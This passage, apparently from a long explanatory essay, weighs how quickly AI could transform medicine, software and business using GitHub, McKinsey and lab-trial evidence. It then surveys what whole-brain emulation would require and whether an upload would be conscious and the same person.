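| 6 months | 0.56 years | 17.9 |

Narayanan says trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, while Amodei expects a delay of about a year for drugs that work very well. Much of their disagreement about medicine is about how long trials of better drugs will take.

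But the calculation covers only one drug. A company with a hundred times as many designs could start many trials at once, and many new drugs might arrive together after four years. So medicine could make great progress in a decade even if every drug took at least four years. The amount of progress depends on whether researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug, and on whether there are enough patients and doctors for all the trials.

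### Evidence from software and business

AI ought to meet the least resistance in software. Programmers adopted it early, their work is already digital, and few regulations stand in the way. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by combining its public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next. The tools weren't randomly assigned, so adopters might have been about to become busier anyway. To check for this, the researchers ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

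They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that complete a task alone. With all three, commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%. The effect shrank at each later stage of production:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
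| Commits | 2.8 |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer who writes 17 times as much code but ships only 30% more releases has hit a bottleneck. Use grew even less than releases. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps had broadly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. A larger share of new apps had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

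The study may understate the gains. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and a count of releases doesn't capture any increase in what each release contains. They also had no data on software that firms write for internal use, which would matter more if Narayanan's guess about in-house programs is right. There are early signs of such a shift. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

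In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explain the bottleneck as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, then deliver it and answer for it. AI speeds up writing the code, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. If that third took no time and nothing else changed, engineers would finish only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that better models alone won't speed up deciding and delivering. This is less certain than the finding that those stages matter today. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to depend partly on whether future tools write better code that needs less review.

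The McKinsey survey found a similar gap in business generally. It ran in May and June 2026 with 1,719 respondents, from 97 countries according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025. The share of large firms scaling up AI agents grew from 27% to 40%, while the share among smaller firms stayed at 22%.

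These answers are unaudited estimates by managers and staff, and people tend to overestimate their own productivity. A yes-or-no question about profit could also miss a growing effect at firms that had already said yes. But Tinkoff and colleagues separately counted "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of profit to AI and call its effect significant, and that group stayed at about 6%. The share who predicted AI-related job cuts in the previous year's survey was also about double the share who then reported any.

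National statistics give more support to the case for rapid change. Exponential View (2026), a newsletter, quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity rose by roughly 2.7%, with output growing while labour input fell. A single figure is weak evidence about AI's effect, because productivity varies from year to year for many reasons.

### Evidence from a laboratory

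Critics often say that success on benchmarks doesn't carry over to practical work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the normal-technology essay, argues that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles complex professional work. Biology offers an unusually direct test of this claim, because language models have beaten experts on written questions about laboratory methods.

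*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone, without human guidance, on tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks.

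Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.759). The models seemed to help with partial progress. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people got through with language models than without them. In cell culture, 68.8% of those with the models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis pooling all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

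This fits the view that hands-on skill is a bottleneck. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. But some of the trouble came from the models, which often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may do this less. Only nine people completed the main sequence, so the trial also couldn't rule out a substantial benefit. We can learn little from it about Amodei's premise, because he imagines an AI directing skilled technicians and robots, and the participants were beginners working on their own. The trial is strong evidence that the high-scoring models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent biologists, but only weak evidence about what experts can do with current systems.

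### Replies to the critics

Defenders of fast change often cite the record growth in AI's users and revenue. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these early users were just curious, that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. They add that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried them on any given day.

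That last example also supports the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that GPT-5 then began choosing the right kind of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. A single product release changed what had looked like a stubborn habit. Revenue is better evidence than user numbers, since customers who keep paying presumably get something for it. But that revenue is a cost to the companies buying AI, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their use of it.

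Another reply is that AI agents could do the adopting. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an agent might read a firm's records, connect itself to the old software, retrain the staff and propose a new way of working. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related doubt about the comparison with past technologies. It argues that when machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, but it is unclear where they would go if machines took over that too. Change also doesn't require every firm to reorganise, since new ones could build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from the rest.

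Coding agents show that adoption can be quick. They emerged in the first half of 2025, and *Agentic Much* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, estimated that between 22% and 29% were using them by 21 February 2026. But these early adopters enjoy new tools, and Demirer and colleagues found that little of the extra code becomes extra releases. Nobody has shown that agents can reorganise a large firm, which involves deciding who has authority and who loses a job as well as connecting software.

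Narayanan responds to the idea of AI running companies partly by arguing that societies should not allow it. He thinks a future in which AI owns firms and hires and fires people would already be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, however well the AI behaved. He and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so anyone who uses it as a forecast has to ask whether governments and firms will hold back, especially if their competitors don't.

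Advocates of a fast route can also point out that sceptics have often underestimated AI. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved almost four decades earlier. This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI won't be able to do some task, but it is a weaker reply to a theory about how technology spreads through society. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay about the next five years was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has acknowledged. This is only one forecaster's record, but it suggests that someone can predict the technology well and still be wrong about how people will use it.

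Finally, a sufficiently intelligent system might find ways round the bottlenecks. In the drug example, it might shorten the four years of trials as well as the six years of design, perhaps through the stronger drugs and better biological markers that Amodei has in mind. The elasticity of 0.25 describes how people used AI tools in existing workflows. Firms may find more ways to substitute AI for people once they have had time to change those workflows.

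Narayanan replies that no amount of thought can overcome some limits. Chaos makes it practically impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, and he believes a surprising number of tasks are like this. He and Kapoor also think that many limits on AI come from law and institutions rather than the AI itself, and that this should remain so. The limit on weather forecasting is fixed, but people can change most of the obstacles the two discuss, such as trial protocols and licensing rules. The disagreement is about how quickly they would.

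The two sides also disagree about what would follow if AI learned to improve itself without people. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would produce superintelligence, because better software can't remove external bottlenecks, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. Their case that it is still some way off includes a 2026 study that, they write in *At a glance*, provides "early evidence from two case studies" that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

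### Observations that would favour each side

Slow effects in the next year or two would be only weak evidence that the critics are right, since even a very fast transformation could begin with little visible change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail, which makes their view harder to test over longer periods.

The most useful evidence would come from the later stages of production. If releases and actual use of software began to rise nearly as fast as commits, the human bottleneck would be easing and the case for rapid change would be strong. If coding agents became far better for several more years and releases still rose by only a few tens of percent, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the outer layers of the sandwich would look right. Similarly, for profits, a large increase in McKinsey's group of high performers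 would be stronger evidence than another rise in the number of firms scaling up agents.

Several years of unusually high productivity growth, concentrated in the industries that use AI most, would be much stronger evidence for fast change than a single estimate of 2.7%. It would also be much stronger evidence if new firms with very few employees took large shares of established markets, because that would show that the economy can change without old firms reorganising first.

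In medicine, the key measure is the time from a drug's first design to its approval. Many more promising molecules would show only that design had become easier. Shorter trials that regulators accept for ordinary diseases, as well as in emergencies like COVID, would be evidence for Amodei's timetable. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and a larger group would also help, particularly if the group included trained technicians. If the technicians also gained little, beginners' inexperience could not fully explain the earlier result.

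## What it would take to run a human brain on a computer

To upload a person, engineers would have to preserve the brain, scan it, trace its wiring, learn the rules by which its neurons respond and change, run the resulting model, and connect it to some kind of body. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Researchers have made a lot of progress on every step, but nobody has completed them all for any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons.

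A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which communicate at synapses, the tiny junctions where one neuron's signal affects another. A rough working figure for the number of synapses is 170 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and a more precise 164 trillion for the neocortex, its folded outer layer. A total of 170 trillion would leave only 6 trillion for the rest of the brain. That might be about right, since one simulation of the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, used 5.4 trillion. But if the true total is several times higher, an emulation needs several times as much memory and computing.

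### Preserving and scanning the brain

The methods that can show every synapse work only on dead tissue. Technicians pump chemicals through the brain to fix its structure as the animal dies. They then remove the brain, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each section with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so whether the person survives depends on whether the upload is that person. Methods that leave the brain intact show far too little detail. Functional MRI gives one combined signal for the tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre, and light microscopes can image only about a millimetre into living tissue.

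To separate the fine branches of neighbouring neurons, each point in the image has to represent a cube about 10 nanometres across. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21 such cubes. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million cubes a second. At the higher rate, one microscope would need

1.2 × 10^21 ÷ (2 × 10^8) = 6 × 10^12 seconds, or about 190,000 years

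Finishing in a decade would therefore take about 19,000 microscopes, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000. The largest piece of human brain scanned in this detail so far is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and scanning it produced 1.4 petabytes of data (1.4 million gigabytes). A whole brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which is over a million times as much and more than a tenth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. New compression methods shrink such images 128-fold, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, an amount that a few very large data centres could store.

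Expansion microscopy may be a cheaper way to scan. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, like the absorbent material in nappies, until the synapses are big enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. In one recent demonstration, a standard microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slowness to the optics, which engineers can improve, rather than the tissue preparation.

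The expanded tissue also shows chemistry that electron microscopes mostly miss. Two synapses can look the same but respond differently because they contain different receptors, the proteins that detect incoming signals. With expansion, researchers can stain the receptors to see which are present. This matters a great deal for uploading, because once a brain is destroyed, nobody can go back and take a measurement that was missed.

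### Tracing the wiring

Software then has to follow every neuron from one image to the next. An axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses 50,000 images in a millimetre if each section is 20 nanometres thick. If a program makes the right connection between neighbouring images 99.99% of the time, its chance of following the axon for the whole millimetre is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%.

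People therefore have to check the results, a step researchers call proofreading. In the cubic millimetre of human brain, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked, and the first release included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000. At the same pace, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people.

Proofreading was also the largest cost in the best-known estimate for mapping a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. The imaging alone would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17. Schons, who led the 2025 report, found brain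 emulation absurd when he read this estimate. He now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions.

The main reason for the fall is PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research that checks whether a traced neuron has a plausible shape. Its developers report that it makes proofreading 84 times as productive. Dividing the Wellcome figure by 84 gives $83–250 million, and adding the original imaging cost brings the total to roughly $280–550 million. So Schons's higher estimate follows fairly directly from this one advance, while $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging, presumably through expansion microscopy. Both estimates assume that a preprint result, obtained on high-quality images, will hold across an entire brain.

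The nonprofit E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode. A computer could then match two pieces of a neuron even if the section between them was missing. Getting the barcodes into nearly every cell is difficult. Researchers deliver them with viruses, and a good virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells.

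The full cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. The cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost about a billion dollars. Schons estimates that, at today's equipment prices, the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each one after that would cost tens of billions.

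### Learning the rules

A connectome shows which neurons can influence each other, but a model also needs equations for what each neuron does with the signals it receives. One of the simplest treats the neuron as a leaky container of electric charge:

T × du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R × I

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u₀ is its resting value, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and T sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the model resets the voltage. Simulating one millisecond this way takes as few as 4 to 40 operations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, can take more than a thousand. Modellers can also divide each neuron into several compartments, because its branches do some of the processing themselves.

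These equations are well established, but they contain numbers that vary from cell to cell. Even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers. The best way to set them is to record living neurons at work, but no one has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The most anyone has recorded is about 80% in young zebrafish, half in the worm, and a little over 1% in mice, or about a million neurons. In humans, a probe inserted during surgery can pick up around a hundred neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think no one will ever be able to record every neuron in a human brain.

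For a human, most of the numbers would have to come from the dead brain's structure and chemistry. Researchers plan to measure both structure and activity in small animals, learn how structure predicts activity, and apply the result to larger brains. Some evidence is encouraging. For example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one part of the mouse cortex. But strength is only one of the properties a model needs, and nobody has shown that the same relationships hold throughout a human brain.

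The hardest gap is plasticity, the way the brain changes with use. Some changes last only seconds, as when a synapse temporarily runs out of the chemical it releases. Others last for hours or years and probably underlie memory. A standard model of lasting change depends on which of two connected neurons fires first. If the sending neuron fires first, the connection gets stronger by

Δw = A × e^(−d/T)

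where d is the delay between the two firings, A is the largest possible change, and T is now a time constant for learning. If the receiving neuron fires first, the connection gets weaker by a similar rule. With T at 20 milliseconds, a delay of 10 milliseconds produces 61% of the maximum change, while a delay of 60 produces only 5%. Real synapses also respond to how often neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts, which this rule leaves out. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new connections and remove old ones.

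Most models of whole brains keep the connections fixed as they were in the scan, so nothing that happens in the model changes it lastingly. Such a model of a person might hold a thought for a few seconds, because activity would still circulate through the network. But it could not remember a conversation an hour later, learn a new name or change its mind for good. It could be useful for research, but running it would hardly count as the person surviving.

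Data on how synapses change during learning are hard to collect. The methods that show synapses in full detail kill the tissue, so they give only one snapshot per brain and can't track changes over time. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a controlled way and preserve different batches at different moments. But neurons in a dish lack the hormones, sleep and normal activity that affect learning in an animal, so the rules found there might be wrong for a working brain.

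Errors in these rules might not show at first. Some sedatives impair the formation of new memories in people who can still walk and talk. Similarly, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem like the original person on the first day and gradually become someone else. It is plausible that people share most of the rules and differ mainly in their wiring, in which case researchers would only have to work out the rules once. However, genetic differences between people affect the proteins involved, and a good upload might have to allow for them.

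### Running the model

The computing requirement depends mostly on synapses, because there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron. In a fairly detailed model, with five compartments per neuron and synapses that change over the short term, each synapse needs about 8 operations per step of a tenth of a millisecond, or 80,000 a second. For 170 trillion synapses, this comes to about 1.36 × 10^19 operations a second. The neurons need about 3.45 million operations a second each, which adds only 0.03 × 10^19. The total is about 1.4 × 10^19, close to the 10^19 that Schons gives for a human brain.

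An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary operations a second, so the number of chips is

1.4 × 10^19 ÷ (6.7 × 10^13) ≈ 209,000

Schons says 20,000 chips would be enough. To reach his total number of operations, each chip would have to perform 500 trillion a second. AI chips can reach such speeds when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers, but the connections in a brain model are scattered and don't fit this pattern well. His lower figure is therefore hard to justify by raw speed.

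If the program updated every synapse at every step, it would need about nine million H100 chips rather than 209,000. At 16 bytes per synapse, the chips would have to read 2.7 × 10^19 bytes of memory a second, and each H100 reads about 3 × 10^12.

Nearly all of that work is unnecessary, because neurons in the human cortex typically fire only 0.5 to 4 times a second. A better program would update each synapse only when a signal arrived, calculating in one step how it had changed since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per signal. At one signal a second per synapse, the synapses would need only 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second in total. The neurons would then account for most of the arithmetic, and about 5,000 chips could do all of it.

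Memory is then the limit. Storing 16 bytes for each synapse takes 2.7 petabytes, and tracking lasting changes roughly doubles this. Storing some of the numbers less precisely could reduce the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill about 44,000 of them. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce the memory to between one and two petabytes, or about 12,500 to 25,000 chips.

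| What limits the model | Chips if every synapse updates at every step | Chips if synapses update only when a signal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | about 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Reading memory | about 9 million | about 4,000 at best |
| Storing the synapses, including lasting changes | about 68,000 | about 10,000 to 40,000 |

A range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips is therefore reasonable, with memory capacity as the limit. Schons's figure of 1 to 3 petabytes gives much the same answer. The low end is the least certain, because nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing most of its synapses. The speed of reading memory could also become the limit again. Chips are much slower at fetching small pieces of data from scattered places, so the table's figure of 4,000 chips could be ten times higher in practice. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the whole range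 rises about sixfold. But newer chips hold up to 288 gigabytes, more than three times as much as an H100.

An emulation on this hardware would not think much faster than a person. With 20,000 chips, each would handle 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them once, even with coarser rounding to save time. Each step can take 100 microseconds at human speed but only 10 at ten times that speed, which is too short for the update alone, even before the chips exchange any signals. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, so early uploads would compete poorly with both people and AI.

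The closest anyone has come so far to running a brain simulation at human scale is a model built by researchers at Fudan University in China. It had 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on about 14,000 chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The researchers largely guessed its wiring from MRI scans of one member of the team. The model could reproduce some features of his brain scans, but it was not an emulation of his brain.

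Hardware is not the main obstacle, however. Schons points out that a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm *C. elegans* has. Scientists have had the worm's connectome since 1986 but still have no good emulation of the worm, because they lack the data to set the emulation's parameters.

### Bodies and molecules

Some critics argue that a faithful emulation would have to include much of the original body as well as the brain. People deprived of sensation or movement can lose normal brain function, so an emulation would need something to sense and a way to act. Our skills are also tuned to our own limbs and muscles, and hormones from the rest of the body constantly affect mood and motivation.

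Defenders of uploading reply that people can lose limbs, receive new organs or hear through an implant while keeping their memories and character. A virtual body might therefore be enough if the brain could adapt to it. This is convincing for limbs, but it assumes that the emulation can learn, which most current models can't do. Hormones are harder to dismiss, since an emulation would need them, or a good substitute, to respond as the person used to. The argument from embodiment shows that an upload needs some kind of body, but not that it needs an exact copy of the old one.

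The physicist Richard Jones raises a deeper objection, arguing that an evolved brain need not have a clean digital level of description. Engineers design computer chips so that small variations in voltage don't change whether a signal counts as a one or a zero. Another machine can therefore reproduce the calculation exactly without simulating the electrons. But the brain evolved, and evolution could use any physical effect that helped. Synapses work through molecules that drift, collide and bind, so an accurate simulation may have to model the molecules themselves.

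An emulation that had to track every atom would be infeasible for the foreseeable future. Atomic simulations usually cover less than a millionth of a second, while the molecular events that matter to a neuron can take milliseconds or longer.

One reply is that an emulation needs only an adequate level of description, which does not have to be digital. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's relaxed standard, a model can ignore noise, including random molecular motion. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, for example, describe quite accurately how a neuron fires by using the average behaviour of many ion channels instead of following each one.

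This reply shows that the exact path of each molecule probably doesn't matter, but a few numbers per synapse still may not be enough, since the average amounts of hundreds of different molecules might all be important. Schons accepts this possibility. Jones's objection is therefore strong against the view that a wiring diagram is nearly enough, but much weaker against the claim that emulation is possible in principle. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to settle how much detail is needed by adding biological detail to models of small animals until the models behave correctly.

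### When it could happen

Schons bases the following estimates on trends and conversations with dozens of experts. The dates for the mouse and the human depend on success with smaller animals first.

| Brain | Cost | When | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | about $100 million | in 3 to 8 years | not given |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s | ten times the cost, ten years later |
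| Human | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s | ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

These dates are informed guesses, and the pessimistic end of the range for humans is close to 2100. The field is so small that a large investment could change them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

More importantly, Schons's dates are for the first human emulation, not for uploading a particular person. He expects that emulation to be generic, behaving like a human brain but not like any specific individual's, because researchers will have to combine data from many people. Uploading a particular person would also require capturing their memories and character from a single brain, which he considers even more speculative.

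Even a superintelligence would probably need a year or more to get a human brain running on a computer, because much of the work is physical and has to happen in order. Better AI could certainly trace neurons, plan experiments and write faster simulations, but neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to study learning. Fixing, expanding and staining tissue takes days for each sample and probably several weeks for a whole brain. Someone would have to build thousands of microscopes. A careful team would then scan at least one mouse, run the emulation and watch how it learned before destroying a human brain. If everything worked the first time, the whole process might take about six months. First attempts at a new procedure rarely work, so a year or longer seems more likely.

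The same reasoning led Amodei to doubt that AI could fit a century of biology into one year. Schons agrees that chemistry and physics limit how fast much of the work can go. But the argument depends on using something like today's methods, and a superintelligence might find better ones. For example, it might replace many of the dish experiments with simulations. It is harder to see how it could scan a living brain, since light scatters in tissue and MRI is far too coarse.

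A delay of a year is also much shorter than Schons's two decades or more. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and people gave it the money and permission, the argument doesn't rule out uploads in the early 2030s. The argument gives a minimum time for the laboratory work and leaves out the social obstacles that Amodei also expects.

### The virtual fly

In March 2026 a video of a virtual fruit fly attracted a lot of attention online. The fly walks towards some food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Eon Systems, the company that made the fly, describes it as a first step towards an emulated brain that controls a virtual body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works.

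The company combined several pieces of published research. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, is based on the connectome of an adult fly, and uses the simple leaky equation. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in the brain's sensory neurons, calculates how the rest of the brain responds, and passes the result to the body. For instance, sugar on the legs activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.

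In a real fly, over 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, which coordinates the legs. Eon Systems reads only a handful of these neurons in its brain model, including two for steering and one for forward speed, and other software then moves the legs. The company had trained that software to imitate how real flies walk, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the movement. The brain model therefore works a bit like a driver with a steering wheel and an accelerator, an analogy the company itself uses.

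The brain model also lacks most of what makes a fly's behaviour flexible. It has almost no learning, plasticity or hormones, so the simulated fly would respond to sugar in the same way whether it was hungry or well fed. It has a visual system, but Eon Systems calls the system's activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The company acknowledges these limits and warns that the simulation doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

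So the fly is part emulation and part imitation. The path from a taste or touch neuron to a command neuron follows a real fly's wiring, and earlier work had shown that this brain model could reproduce parts of feeding and grooming without a body. That is a real achievement, but the lifelike walk, which probably impressed viewers most, comes from software that copies the outward movement, so it provides very little evidence about whether the brain model is right.

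In an experiment called the "digital sphinx", researchers trained a network based on the connectome of a worm, an animal with no legs, to walk a virtual fly's body. It walked convincingly, but it wasn't an emulated fly. Convincing movement therefore can't show that a model has reproduced an animal's brain, because training can produce that movement with a different animal's connectome.

Reviewers of the experiment pointed out that the researchers had not run the same test with a random network, or with the worm's connections shuffled. Without such a control, we can't tell whether the worm's wiring helped or whether almost any network of a similar size would have learned to walk. The warning about judging a brain model by its behaviour holds either way, but the experiment is no evidence that a worm's connectome is especially good at controlling bodies.

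The same control would be a good test of any claimed emulation. If a fly model behaved just as well after someone shuffled its connections, the connectome would be contributing nothing. Researchers can also switch particular neurons on or off in both the animal and the model to see whether the same things change. Zebrafish may soon allow a stricter test. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one young fish for two hours, then scanned the same fish's brain, and Schons expects its full connectome in 2026. Modellers could then check whether the fish's own wiring helps them predict activity they have not yet seen better than a shuffled version does.

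## Whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and would be you

For a person to live on as an emulation of their brain, the emulation would have to be conscious, meaning that it has experiences, and it would have to be the same person as the original. Even a perfect emulation would not be enough without both. An emulation could talk with the family and remember their birthdays without experiencing any of it. If it did have experiences but was somebody else, the original person would be dead and a new person would have their memories.

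No instrument detects consciousness, so nobody could directly check whether an upload was conscious. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) points out that a complete physical description of a mouse would not obviously tell us what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything at all. The case for conscious uploads must therefore rest mainly on argument.

### Replacing a brain one part at a time

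Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. If they are right, a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious.

Chalmers favours functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, but nobody knows how a brain could be either, and he sees no difference in principle that would allow one and rule out the other. This helps less than it may seem to, because each of us knows from our own case that at least one brain is conscious, and we have no such example for computers. His gradual replacement argument is much stronger. It imagines surgeons replacing a conscious person's brain, piece by piece, with electronic parts:

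1. Each new part responds to its inputs exactly as the old one did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before.
2. The person therefore behaves just as they would have without the operation. They go on saying that they are conscious, even when no neurons remain.
3. During the process, consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain throughout.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly. If replacing one region seemed to end it, the surgeons could replace that region in ten smaller pieces, and then divide those pieces again. Either consciousness would fade over several pieces, or it would vanish with a single neuron or even a part of one, which is hard to believe.
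5. It is also unlikely to fade. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while describing a sunset as vividly as ever and believing the description.
6. So consciousness most probably remains, and the fully electronic brain is conscious.

An upload made from a scan would have the same organisation as that electronic brain, so the conclusion would apply to it too. Chalmers uses a related argument, which he calls "dancing qualia", to conclude that the upload would also have the same kinds of experience as the original.

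Critics often object that a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious, just as a computer model of a volcano doesn't erupt. Chalmers agrees that simulation doesn't preserve some properties, such as the wetness of a rainstorm. But a simulated computer is still a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation. If his argument works, the same is true of consciousness, and simulation would preserve it too.

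The first step assumes that a perfect replacement part is possible. If some of what a neuron does can't be computed, no program could replace it, and Chalmers accepts that the argument would then fail at this step. The argument also doesn't cover a rough emulation. A model whose connections never change with experience, like most of today's brain models, would soon behave differently from the person. Someone could accept all six steps and still doubt that such a model is conscious.

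The fifth step is easier to attack. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient with an electronic assistant that supplies forgotten names. The patient probably knows about the assistant, but people with brain implants might not notice that the implants were doing the work, because they could still do everything they used to do. If machines can't think, these people's minds would shrink without their knowing it.

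Some neurological patients are blind but insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But those patients have damaged brains, whereas a partial upload's memory, attention and judgement would all work normally. Such a deep mistake, with no failure of function to explain it, is hard to believe but not contradictory. The argument therefore gives some reason to think that uploads could be conscious, but doesn't prove it.

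### The Chinese room and the biological objections

The best-known objection to conscious computers comes from John Searle. He imagines sitting in a room while people outside pass him slips of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He uses an enormous rule book in English to look up which characters to write in reply. His replies are so good that Chinese speakers believe the room understands them, but Searle doesn't understand any of the Chinese. He thinks a computer is in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules.

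A common reply to the Chinese room argument is that Searle is only one part of the system, and a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either. The rule book could also produce fluent replies in a completely different way from a brain, so the example is more convincing as a warning against judging minds by their conversation than as an objection to emulating a brain. Searle would answer that an emulation still only manipulates symbols, which leaves the dispute over whether the right organisation is enough for a mind.

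Most philosophers agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but far fewer reject machine consciousness. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 7,685 academic philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed it. Among those who answered the question, 67% said the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18% said it does. On whether some future AI systems will be conscious, 39% accepted the claim and 27% rejected it. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, favoured by 33%.

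Biological objections focus more on living tissue than on symbols. Bess argues in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* that consciousness is closely tied to the workings of a living organism in a social setting. The philosopher Susan Schneider takes seriously the possibility that computer chips are the wrong material for consciousness. Agar suggests that thoughts running a million times faster than ours might go by too quickly to be conscious, since we are unaware of the very fast processing that lets us catch a ball or keep our balance. An upload could avoid this by running at human speed, but it would then lose the extra speed that is one of the main attractions of leaving the brain.

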